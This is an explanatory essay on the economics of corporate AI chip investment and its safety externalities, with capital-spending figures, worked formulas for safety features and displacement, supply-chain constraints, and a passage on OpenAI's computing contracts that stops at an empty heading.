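# Private incentives and safety externalities in corporate AI hardware investment

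## What a safety externality of AI hardware spending is

Modern AI systems run on AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known examples. Companies install these chips by the tens of thousands in data centres. The number of chips, their speed and the hours they run determine how much calculation, or compute, an AI developer can use. More compute generally lets developers build more capable models and serve more users.

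Companies invest in AI hardware for commercial reasons, but their spending also changes how safe AI is for people outside the deals. A safety externality is a harmful or beneficial effect on those people's safety for which the parties to the investment neither pay nor are paid. The risks covered are misuse of AI (for a cyberattack, say), loss of human control over AI systems, theft of models, and diversion, which means moving chips to a buyer or country that export law forbids.

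### Who invests, and what they want

Chip designers such as Nvidia spend years engineering a product before it sells. They want high margins and customers who return for the next generation. Manufacturers, chiefly Taiwan's TSMC, make the chips in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars, and they want orders large and steady enough to keep those factories full. Cloud companies buy the chips, install them in data centres and rent them out. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic want compute to train new models and run existing ones for users. These roles overlap a good deal. Google, for example, designs TPUs, runs a cloud business and develops the Gemini models.

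Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta dominate purchases of AI hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles their 2026 plans for capital spending, which is spending on buildings and equipment.

| Company | Plan as of January 2026 | Plan as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
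| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The October plans total $720 billion to $740 billion. Adding SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI and plans to spend up to $88 billion, brings the total to as much as $828 billion, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026).

These sums are larger than spending on AI chips alone. Amazon's total includes its retail business; its cloud arm, AWS, accounted for about $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went to servers and networking equipment, and the rest went to data centres. The sums also omit some AI hardware spending. Meta has committed only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the finished buildings.

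Executives justify the spending by pointing to demand. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon told investors that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

Most of these firms, however, no longer generate enough cash from their business to cover the investment. Rijo reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026) that Alphabet's third-quarter capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow, and that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Lenders and shareholders are therefore also investing in AI hardware.

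Lenders want interest and repayment on time. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, around 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Lenders are attracted partly by the interest rates. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reported that borrowers in a hurry to build will pay good rates. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes how some of the debt is taken on by separate companies that own the data centres and borrow from private lenders, which keeps the loans off the cloud company's balance sheet. Smaller cloud firms sometimes pledge their GPUs as collateral, according to Investment Executive's *The AI buildout has entered its debt era*.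 A lender with GPUs as collateral wants them to keep their resale value, so it has some reason to dislike a safety feature that limits who may run them.

Shareholders want the spending to turn into profit. Alphabet's cloud revenue more than doubled, but its shares fell by almost 13% in a day after its October results because earnings and total revenue missed expectations. Amazon's shares fell by roughly 7%, while Microsoft's rose by about 4% on strong cloud growth. Meta's investors also want to know how the money will become shareholder returns, as Gerut noted in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026).

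### Externalities and public goods

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. The textbook case is a factory that pollutes a river where other people fish. A cloud company that rents out AI chips without checking its customers creates a harmful externality when a criminal group uses those chips for a cyberattack. A chip that keeps a model encrypted while the model runs creates a beneficial one, because it makes the model harder to steal and protects people whom a thief could have harmed with it.

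Hardware spending has other side effects that are not safety externalities. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that heavy borrowing by technology companies could raise the cost of capital for other businesses, and that a slump among technology companies could spread through the economy. These effects may be large, but they affect people's finances rather than their safety from AI.

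A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, uses the standard terms non-rivalrous and non-excludable, and gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. An AI chip is rivalrous and excludable, because other companies can't use it while one company does, and its owner decides who gets access. Because chips are rivalrous, one investor's order can leave fewer for other buyers, an effect known as displacement. But the use of a chip can affect a public good. If a hardware feature lowers the risk of an AI-enabled catastrophe, everyone benefits, including people who have never bought a chip.

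Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may under-provide AI safety because a company pays for its own safety measures but cannot capture all of their benefits. Each company also has a reason to free-ride by spending less and benefiting from the safety that others pay for. Customers have the same incentive. A bank that rents computing power will pay to protect its own data, but it is unlikely to pay extra for a small reduction in a danger it shares with billions of people.

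Under-provision has exceptions. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", an actor that gains enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. They apply it to states, but a company can be in the same position. If customers pay enough for a security feature, the company will build it, and outsiders will be protected for free.

### Intended, foreseen and unconsidered effects

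A firm may intend a safety effect, foresee it without intending it, or not consider it at all. Suppose a cloud company installs chips that encrypt the models on them. Outsiders get the same protection whatever the company's reason for choosing the chips. The company intends that effect if it chose them to keep dangerous models away from thieves. It only foresees the effect if it chose them to win contracts from banks, knowing that the public would also be a little safer. It does not consider the effect if it wanted the fastest chips on the market and they happened to come with encryption.

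A firm can therefore foresee an effect it does not intend, and whether it does so matters for what might change its behaviour. A company that has never considered a danger may act once someone points it out, at least if the danger threatens the company too. If a company foresees harm to others and goes ahead because the investment pays, hearing about the harm again will not change its behaviour, and a different price or a rule is needed.

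Outsiders can rarely tell which situation they are looking at, and public statements help only a little. Fitzgerald counted mentions of "superintelligence" on the October earnings calls and found none on Amazon's or Alphabet's. But managers hold those calls for shareholders, who ask about returns, so the lack of mentions is poor evidence of what the managers considered when they ordered the chips. It is usually more useful to ask what the firm would gain or lose by acting differently.

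### A test for safety features

Consider a chip company that could add a safety feature to its product. Let *v* be what customers will pay for the feature, *a* the loss that the company itself avoids by having it, and *c* the feature's cost to the company, including any sales it loses. All three are amounts per chip. A company that cares only about profit adds the feature when

*v* + *a* > *c*.

Now let *x* be the benefit to outsiders, meaning everyone except the company and its customers. Society as a whole gains when

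*v* + *a* + *x* > *c*.

The company's interest and the public's part when *c* lies between *v* + *a* and *v* + *a* + *x*.

Suppose the feature costs the company $60 per chip. Customers will pay $20 for it, the company avoids $10 of its own losses, and outsiders gain $100. The company declines to add the feature because its own benefit is only $30, even though society would gain $130, or $70 after the cost. A payment to the company of more than $30 per chip would make the feature worth adding, and outsiders would still come out ahead if they funded all of it, as long as it stayed below $100. The payment only moves money from one party to another, so the $70 net gain comes entirely from the feature.

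The company can learn *v* from its customers and most of *c* from its engineers, but *a* and *x* are harder to estimate. Both are expected values, the size of a loss multiplied by how much the feature lowers its probability. Suppose the company sells a million chips, and the feature lowers the chance of an incident that would cost outsiders $100 billion by one in a thousand. The expected benefit to outsiders is $100 million, or $100 per chip. If the true reduction is one in ten thousand, *x* is $10 and the total benefit is $40, so the company seems right to decline a feature that costs $60. Nobody can measure such small probabilities directly, so disagreements about hardware safety are often disagreements about the size of *x*.

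The value of *a* depends partly on the law, because courts and regulators can turn harm to outsiders into a loss for the firm. In an example from outside hardware, Gerut reported that Meta's $10 billion settlement with state attorneys general over the safety of young users cut its operating income in the third quarter of 2026 from $22.9 billion to $13 billion. A company that expects such losses has a larger *a* and will pay for more safety even if it has no concern for the public.

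Profit that a company loses to a rival may not be a loss to society. Suppose that of the $60 cost, $25 is engineering and silicon, and $35 is profit that goes to a rival because some buyers distrust the feature. The rival gains about as much as the company loses, so the cost to society may be nearer $25 than $60. With *x* at only $10, the feature brings $40 of benefit, so it is worth adding if the cost is $25 but not if it is $60. Society does lose something if buyers end up with a worse chip, or if the rival is less careful about its customers, and a national government may also count profit that moves abroad as a loss. Still, if every seller had to add the feature, buyers could not avoid it by switching to a rival. The company would then compare $30 with $25 and have no reason to object, which is one argument for the rules and payments that governments might use to close the gap.

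The test also works for investments that harm outsiders, with *x* as a negative number. If each chip in a data centre earns the owner $40 more than it costs and adds $100 of expected harm to others, the owner builds the data centre and society is $60 worse off per chip. Customers often value a feature at more than they pay for it. The test leaves out this surplus, which is a benefit to society, so it is slightly too strict on safety features.

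### Owners and staff share in a catastrophe

A serious objection to this way of describing the problem is that a catastrophe big enough to worry the public would also destroy the wealth of the people who own and run AI companies, and might kill them. Part of the harm is therefore already included in *a*, and a well-informed company should not want to race towards disaster. On this view, AI firms are dangerous mainly when they don't know what their products will do, and the remedy is research into the risks more than a tax on them.

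The usual reply is that the insiders' share of the loss is small compared with their share of the profit. Suppose an investment earns $1 billion for a firm's one million owners and staff, and adds an expected harm of $80 billion that falls evenly on the world's 8 billion people. Each insider gains $1,000 and loses $10, so they go ahead. The firm takes into account only 1/8,000 of the expected harm, and everyone else bears the rest.

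That reply is weak when the harm is death. A person who dies loses everything however many others die with her, so a large population does not dilute her share of the harm. Suppose an executive would gain $1 million from an investment and values her own survival at $20 million. Self-interest alone should stop her once she believes the project adds more than a 5% chance of killing her. Below 5%, her interest differs greatly from the public's. She would still gain from a project that adds a 1% chance of human extinction, which is an expected loss of 80 million lives. The objection is therefore strongest for people who think a catastrophe is fairly likely and would kill everyone, and much weaker for those who think it improbable or who expect harms, such as cyberattacks, that mostly fall on others.

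The reply is also somewhat weaker when ownership is broad. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that a handful of technology stocks make up an outsized share of the S&P 500 index, in which millions of Americans have invested. Someone who holds the whole index through a pension owns part of the companies that an AI disaster would damage as well as the companies that might cause it. Such shareholders bear more of the loss, though each has very little say over what any company buys. Executives and engineers may also give *x* some weight because they care about other people.

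Even a well-informed executive who fears for her own life may still go ahead if she expects a competitor to take the chips and build the same system anyway. Refusing would then cost her the profit and barely reduce her danger. In the test, *a* is the loss that the firm's own decision avoids, which can be close to zero even for a catastrophe that would kill everyone at the firm.

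## How to estimate the safety effect of a hardware investment

An executive who expects a competitor to take any chips she refuses is predicting full displacement, meaning that every chip her company buys would otherwise have gone to another buyer. Displacement matters to the public too, because the safety effect of an investment is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. A dangerous use of chips therefore adds little danger if somebody else would have used them the same way.

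An estimate starts with what would have happened without the investment: how many of the chips the manufacturer would have made anyway, who would have bought them, and what those buyers would have done with them. The next step is to list the ways the investment affects safety and judge the sign, size and timing of each effect.

### How chips affect safety

The most discussed channel is faster capability. More chips let a developer train a stronger model sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control it. People who worry about loss of control count this as a harm, and it takes effect within months, once the new model has finished training. More chips also let a cloud company serve a capable model to more people, some of whom will misuse it. But a software company can rent the same chips to find flaws in its own code before attackers do. Attackers may still benefit first, because they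 can exploit a flaw on the day they find it, while a defender has to write a fix and get everyone to install it.

Safety research also needs chips, because researchers test their methods by training and running models, but its benefits are slow and uncertain. Stronger security, such as encryption on the chip, depends more on which chips a company buys than on how many, and it helps from the day the company installs them.

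The channels' combined effect depends on timing, because research that produces results in 2030 can't prevent an accident in 2028. Even idle chips may affect safety later, since their owner could start using them all at once (compute overhang).

The balance among the channels depends largely on how the owner divides its chips among uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative split for an AI developer. The table combines these shares, which add up to 98%, with invented effects per chip, where negative numbers are harms. Serving customers has an effect of zero, on the assumption that misuse and better defence cancel out.

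| Use of the chips | Share | Invented effect per chip | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research to raise capabilities | 64% | −2 | −1.28 |
| Serving customers | 19% | 0 | 0 |
| Safeguards that screen for misuse | 4% | +2 | +0.08 |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | +5 | +0.20 |
| Idle | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| Average chip | | | −1.00 |

Larsen and Dean propose that developers move chips away from capabilities research, and they give a second split in which capabilities research gets 19%, safeguards 11%, other research 11% and customers 51%. With the same invented effects, the average chip scores +0.39. The hardware is the same in both cases, so a count of a company's chips is little help in estimating their effect unless the company also discloses how it uses them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report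 how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Even full disclosure would show only how chips are used on average, while the effect of a new purchase depends on how the additional chips are used. The two may differ. For example, a developer that already serves all its customers might put every new chip into research.

### The displacement formula

Suppose an investor buys *N* chips. Let displacement, *d*, be the share of those chips that other buyers would otherwise have bought. Let *e_b* be the safety effect of each chip if the investor owns it, and *e_o* its effect if one of those other buyers owns it.

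With the purchase, the chips have a total effect of *N* × *e_b*. Without it, other buyers would have had *dN* chips, with a total effect of *dN* × *e_o*, and the manufacturer would never have made the rest. The safety effect of the purchase, *S*, is the difference:

*S* = *N*(*e_b* − *d* × *e_o*).

If a company buys 100,000 chips with *d* = 0.8, and each chip does one unit of harm whoever owns it, then both effects are −1 and *S* = 100,000 × (−1 + 0.8) = −20,000. The purchase is harmful only because 20,000 of the chips would not otherwise exist. If the displaced buyers are more dangerous, with *e_o* = −1.5, then *S* = 100,000 × (−1 + 1.2) = +20,000. The company still does 100,000 units of harm with its chips, but it has kept 80,000 chips from buyers who would have done 120,000 units of harm with them.

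The purchase's net safety effect changes sign at *d* = *e_b*/*e_o*. In the second example that is 1/1.5, so the purchase makes the public safer if displacement is above two-thirds and less safe if it is below. When both effects are harmful, the purchase helps only if the other buyers are more than 1/*d* times as harmful as the investor. That threshold is 1.25 times at a displacement of 0.8, 2 times at 0.5, and 5 times at 0.2.

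If the buyer and the displaced users would have opposite effects on safety, no level of displacement changes the sign of the net effect. The purchase always improves safety when a beneficial buyer displaces harmful users, and always reduces it when a harmful buyer displaces beneficial users.

Displacement can also be negative. If rivals respond to a large order by increasing their own orders, and manufacturers expand production to fill them, other buyers end up with more chips than they would have had. With *d* = −0.2 and both effects at −1, buying 100,000 chips does 120,000 units of harm.

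### Would other buyers be worse?

AI developers often defend their purchases by saying that somebody less careful would otherwise be in their place. Under the formula, this defence holds only if other buyers could get most of the chips and would be more than 1/*d* times as harmful per chip, where *d* is displacement. If rivals are 10% more harmful per chip than the developer, displacement must be above about 0.91.

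The estimate also compares the investor with the buyers who would otherwise have received the chips, and these may not include the rival that the investor fears. When supply is short, the buyers who miss out tend to be those with less money or weaker ties to the seller. Suppose that a reckless developer, at −5 per chip, would have received a tenth of the displaced chips, and ordinary companies, at −0.5 per chip, would have received the rest. The displaced buyers then average −0.95 per chip, slightly better than the investor's −1. With displacement at 0.8, the purchase does 24,000 units of harm, even though one of the displaced buyers is five times as dangerous per chip as the investor.

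Two competing developers can each justify a hardware order by claiming that the other is worse, and at most one of them can be right. That alone doesn't show that a particular developer is wrong. A careful company at the frontier may also influence regulation or set a standard that customers come to expect from its competitors, and an estimate should include such benefits in *e_b*. But the company is judging itself, with a large profit at stake, so outsiders have reason to ask for evidence of how it uses its chips.

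### What limits the supply of chips

Displacement depends on how other buyers and manufacturers respond when somebody places an additional order. Suppose that a 1% rise in price makes the other buyers cut their orders by *h*% and makes manufacturers raise output by *g*%. An additional order pushes up the price until the chips that others give up and the new output together fill it. For a small order, this gives

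*d* = *h*/(*h* + *g*).

If *h* is 1 and manufacturers can barely expand, with *g* at 0.25, displacement is 0.8. If they have time to build factories and *g* rises to 3, displacement falls to 0.25. In practice, sellers often ration chips among customers instead of raising the price until demand matches supply. When the factories are full, the result is similar to *g* = 0, because every extra chip for one customer comes out of another customer's allocation.

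A finished AI chip needs a processor made on a silicon wafer, stacks of fast memory, and advanced packaging to join them, and all three were scarce in 2026. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's two most advanced manufacturing processes and its CoWoS packaging were still short in September. TSMC was adjusting how it divided this capacity among customers, and Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, received more of it, which is fairly direct evidence of high displacement. TSMC's chief, C. C. Wei, later told a room of customers and equipment makers that "we have no extra wafers", and blamed the equipment makers (Shilov, 2026, *'Remember his face'*). Packaging equipment is also in short supply, with a wait of eight months according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

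Memory may take longer to recover. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory in AI chips, needs three to four times as many wafers as ordinary memory, according to *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026). TrendForce, a market research firm, expects HBM's price to rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit in 2027, while the production lines that stack it grow far more slowly. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reports that by August 2026, memory makers had finished much of their negotiation over who would get their 2027 capacity. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028, according to *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026). He gains when customers hurry to order, but the early sale of 2027 capacity supports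 his forecast.

Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips for other companies, is short of optical components and circuit boards as well as wafers, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*. Because a chip needs all of these parts, relieving one shortage may not produce any more chips. A displacement of 0.8 or more therefore seems reasonable for chips due in 2027.

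But some displaced buyers would not have used the capacity for AI. Apple is one of TSMC's two largest users of advanced manufacturing and packaging, and memory makers produce HBM from wafers that could have become memory for phones and laptops. A phone has roughly no effect on AI safety. Suppose a quarter of the displaced capacity would have gone into phones and the rest to AI companies with an *e_o* of −1.5. The average *e_o* is then about −1.1. At a displacement of 0.8, the purchase that made the public 20,000 units safer now makes it 10,000 units less safe.

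High prices and large orders increase production over several years. Shortages at TSMC have already pushed demand towards other chip manufacturers, packaging companies and overseas factories (Chen, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, 2026). TSMC's estimates of the equipment it needs nearly doubled within two quarters, and even an expansion of 20 factories falls short of demand (AsiaAI.FYI, *TSMC's 20-Fab Expansion Fails to Meet AI Demand*, 2026). AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, plans to supply far more AI chips in 2027 (TechSpot, *AMD vows to massively increase AI chip supply in 2027*, 2026). But AMD also relies on TSMC, and some of its additional chips may use capacity that other designers wanted, so its plan is only limited evidence that total production will grow.

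An order for immediate delivery therefore mostly changes who gets existing chips, while a five-year purchase commitment gives manufacturers a reason to build more. This difference can change the sign of the safety effect. With *e_b* at −1 and *e_o* at −1.5, a purchase of 100,000 chips scores +20,000 at a displacement of 0.8 but −62,500 at 0.25. A developer can be right that its rivals would have taken this year's chips, even if its long-term orders greatly increase the number of chips used dangerously.

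### How much capability the chips add

The size of *e_b* depends heavily on how much capability a developer gets from more compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this by placing 179 AI models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 standard tests. They then related a model's capability, *C*, to the number of operations used to train it, *F*:

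*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *k* measures how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two, the researchers compared models within each of three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share the same training recipe and differ mainly in size, so they could estimate *k* from the differences in capability. It averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Since exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

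The frontier of capability advanced by 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms account for a little over half of that, and larger training runs account for the remaining 0.25 units or so. That remainder fits the growth in compute, which Our World in Data, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, put at roughly 4.3-fold a year for notable models since 2010 (0.168 × ln 4.3 ≈ 0.25). But the three Llama families gave very different values of *k*, and estimates of the yearly fall in required compute range from no fall at all to 50-fold, so the sixfold figure is useful mainly as a rough guide.

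By the same equation, doubling the compute in a training run adds 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 units. The frontier advanced that far in two and a half months at its average pace. A developer with a million chips that adds 100,000, and scales up its training runs to match, gains about 11 days. A smaller developer that goes from 100,000 chips to 200,000 gains two and a half months, but it starts from a lower level, so other companies may already offer the capabilities it reaches. The effect per chip therefore depends on how many chips the owner already has. The displacement formula works best for purchases that are small compared with the buyers' existing stock.

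These conversions may already be out of date. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and the trend doesn't show how much of the fall came from additional chips.

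Algorithms may matter even more than the 2025 estimates imply. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Our World in Data estimates 9.4 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but this is an outside estimate, and Kaplan writes that outside estimates for Claude have typically been too high.

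Some readers took this as bad news for plans to govern AI by monitoring large collections of chips. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) argued that developers with smaller, unmonitored collections might soon build dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more. In the displacement formula, backslashN's concern is about *e_o*, because buyers who lose most of their chips to a large investor may still be able to do considerable harm with the rest.

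It does not follow that chips are unimportant. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need chips to find better algorithms in the first place. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

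Doubling research compute while labour stays the same multiplies the pace by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. If labour also doubles because AI systems do more of the work, the pace doubles.

Tadepalli applied the model to Anthropic, where the evaluation group METR had estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in research. He argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the additional research chips that Anthropic would have had good reason to buy. He infers those purchases from Anthropic's incentives rather than from a published count of its chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the dispute.

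Compute and algorithms are also hard to separate because some algorithms give large gains only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that improves the efficiency of a small training run by a factor of 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by a factor of 4. A developer short of chips would get little from such a discovery. Because of this, and because developers also use chips in research, an equation with separate terms for compute and algorithms probably understates what chips contribute.

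Better algorithms also limit how long displacement protects anyone. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer with half the chips reaches the same capability less than five months later. The delay helps if defenders use those months well. But an estimate that treats the displaced buyer's harm as prevented rather than delayed will make the purchase look too safe. Algorithms have cut compute requirements for a long time, though more slowly in the past. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, fell 44-fold in seven years.

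### Shareholders

Somebody who buys existing Nvidia or Alphabet shares pays the previous owner, not the company, so the purchase adds no chips unless it changes what the company does. But when a company sells new shares, as Alphabet did in the third quarter of 2026, it gets the money and can spend it on hardware.

Trading existing shares can still matter indirectly. If many people refuse to own a company's shares, the price must fall until others are willing to hold them. A lower price means that the company has to give up more of itself to raise the same money, so its cost of capital rises and fewer projects are worth doing. Buying shares works in the opposite direction. Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated how large this effect is when some investors avoid companies that they consider harmful. Their approximation is

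rise in the cost of capital ≈ *m* × *V* × *q*/(1 − *q*) × (1 − *r*²).

Here *m* is the additional return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, *V* is the avoided companies' fraction of the market, *q* is the fraction of wealth belonging to investors who avoid them, and *r* is the correlation between the returns of avoided and other companies. When *r* is close to 1, the two groups' shares are near substitutes, so other investors need only a tiny discount to hold more of the avoided shares.

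For the United States, Berk and van Binsbergen used a 6% additional return, a 27% market share for the avoided companies, 2% of wealth held by investors who avoid them, and a correlation of 0.93. With these figures, the cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points). It would rise by only 10.6 basis points even if investors who avoid these companies held a third of all wealth. They also found that when companies entered an index of socially responsible firms, their share prices rose by 0.24%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Berk told Stanford Business in *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies* that at least 86% of investors would have to hold only clean shares to change the cost of capital by one percentage point.

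AI companies make up a large part of the stock market, so the effect on them could be somewhat bigger. Suppose that they are 30% of it, that their returns have a correlation of 0.8 with the rest, and that investors with 2% of all wealth refuse to own them. The formula then gives about 1.3 basis points, or $13 million a year on $100 billion of capital, which is unlikely to change many of the largest buyers' orders. Economists disagree about how far investors can influence companies this way. In the model in *Climate Impact Investing* (De Angelis, Tankov and Zerbib, 2022), environmentally minded investors do push companies to cut emissions, but the effect is also limited at those investors' present share of wealth.

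Shareholders can also vote. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares voting with selling shares in a model where each company can pay a fixed cost to stop harming the public, and some investors give a little weight to other people's welfare. If these investors sell, selfish investors buy the shares at a slight discount, which undoes much of the effect. If a majority votes for the clean option, every shareholder shares the cost, including those who voted against it.

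For example, the chemical company DuPont could have spent $19 million on incineration in 1984 to avoid pollution that did about $350 million of harm. An investor with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 would have lost about 19 cents if DuPont had paid. She would vote for incineration if she were willing to give up 19 cents for a social gain of $331 million. Selling shares requires much more altruism. If every company faced DuPont's choice, investors would sell only if some of them were willing to give up 19 cents for a social gain of less than $5.

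Large shareholders lose more from a costly safety feature than small ones do. Suppose a feature costs a chip company $30 million, net of the revenue and savings it brings, and benefits outsiders by $100 million. A diversified investor who owns a hundred-millionth of the company loses 30 cents, while a founder who owns 20% loses $6 million. Everyone but the founder gains a total of $76 million, net of the other shareholders' $24 million loss. She votes for the feature only if she values a dollar for others at least about 8% as much as a dollar for herself. This is a practical problem at Meta and Alphabet, where the founders' shares carry extra votes.

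The case for voting also depends on assumptions that fit AI poorly. Broccardo and colleagues assume that the vote is binding and that everyone knows the size of the harm, but investors in AI disagree about whether more chips are harmful at all. If most shareholders are purely selfish, voting achieves nothing, while selling shares can achieve a little. A campaign to sell may also draw public attention to a danger, which Broccardo and colleagues do not model.

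A small shareholder who buys or sells shares barely changes *N* in the displacement formula, but a successful shareholder vote can change *e_b*. If a vote made a company use 100,000 chips more carefully, raising *e_b* from −1 to −0.9 per chip, the public would be 10,000 units safer. Displacement would not reduce that gain, because the chips would stay with the same owner.

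## OpenAI's computing contracts and the suppliers that finance them

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rents most of its computing power, some of it under contracts that last for decades. Contracts that long determine who gets this year's chips and also give manufacturers and builders a reason to expand. Some of OpenAI's suppliers also give it money or shares, or take on part of the risk that it cannot pay.

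### From chip factories to computing contracts

In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He argued that reaching AGI soon could be safer than reaching it later, partly because of "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A compute overhang is available computing power that AI developers have not yet used, so capability could jump once they do.

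A year later the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely predicted in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that Altman would never raise that much, but pointed out that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment.

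In 2025 OpenAI turned to contracts with chip designers and cloud companies, which often measure computing capacity by the electricity it needs. One gigawatt (GW) can power as many as 750,000 American homes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026).

| Supplier | Agreement in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | At least 10 GW of systems, and an investment of up to $100 billion in OpenAI | $30 billion of OpenAI shares, and a guarantee of up to $105 billion for data centres in Ohio |
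| AMD | 6 GW of GPUs, and a right for OpenAI to buy about 10% of AMD | A first specialist cloud provider, with 0.46 GW due from 2027 |
| Broadcom | 10 GW of custom chips | About $350 billion of obligations |
| Oracle | $300 billion of cloud computing | Funding for construction secured |
| Microsoft | $250 billion of cloud computing | Still $250 billion |
| Amazon | $38 billion of cloud computing | $138 billion |

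The Nvidia agreement changed the most. Nvidia had promised to invest in stages, as each block of capacity came online. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 the companies still had not signed, and that Nvidia was warning shareholders it might never complete the investment. In early 2026 the plan became a $30 billion share purchase, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Nvidia then backed a campus in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI can get up to about 8 GW. The first 0.8 GW should open by 2028.

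AMD's chips are arriving gradually. OpenAI planned to start installing the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, according to Capacity, a trade publication. In November the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply 457 megawatts, less than 8% of the 6 GW. The first of this capacity should open in the first half of 2027 and the last by early 2028 (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). This is weak evidence of a delay, because other suppliers may have unannounced contracts. The Broadcom agreement covers OpenAI's own chip.

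Oracle expects $60 billion a year from OpenAI between 2027 and 2031. In November 2026, Oracle said it had all the money it needed for the current round of construction, including funds from its own suppliers, the Russian trade site ServerNews reported in *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also keeps adding suppliers. In October it said it planned to buy Google's TPUs, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

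Estimates of what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730 billion of signed contracts. An April estimate by the research firm PitchBook (2026) was higher, at more than $1.15 trillion, mainly because it included $350 billion for Broadcom and $90 billion for AMD. Very little of this is recorded as debt. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look* reports that at the end of March OpenAI had no debt but about $665 billion of purchase commitments.

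### The compute overhang argument

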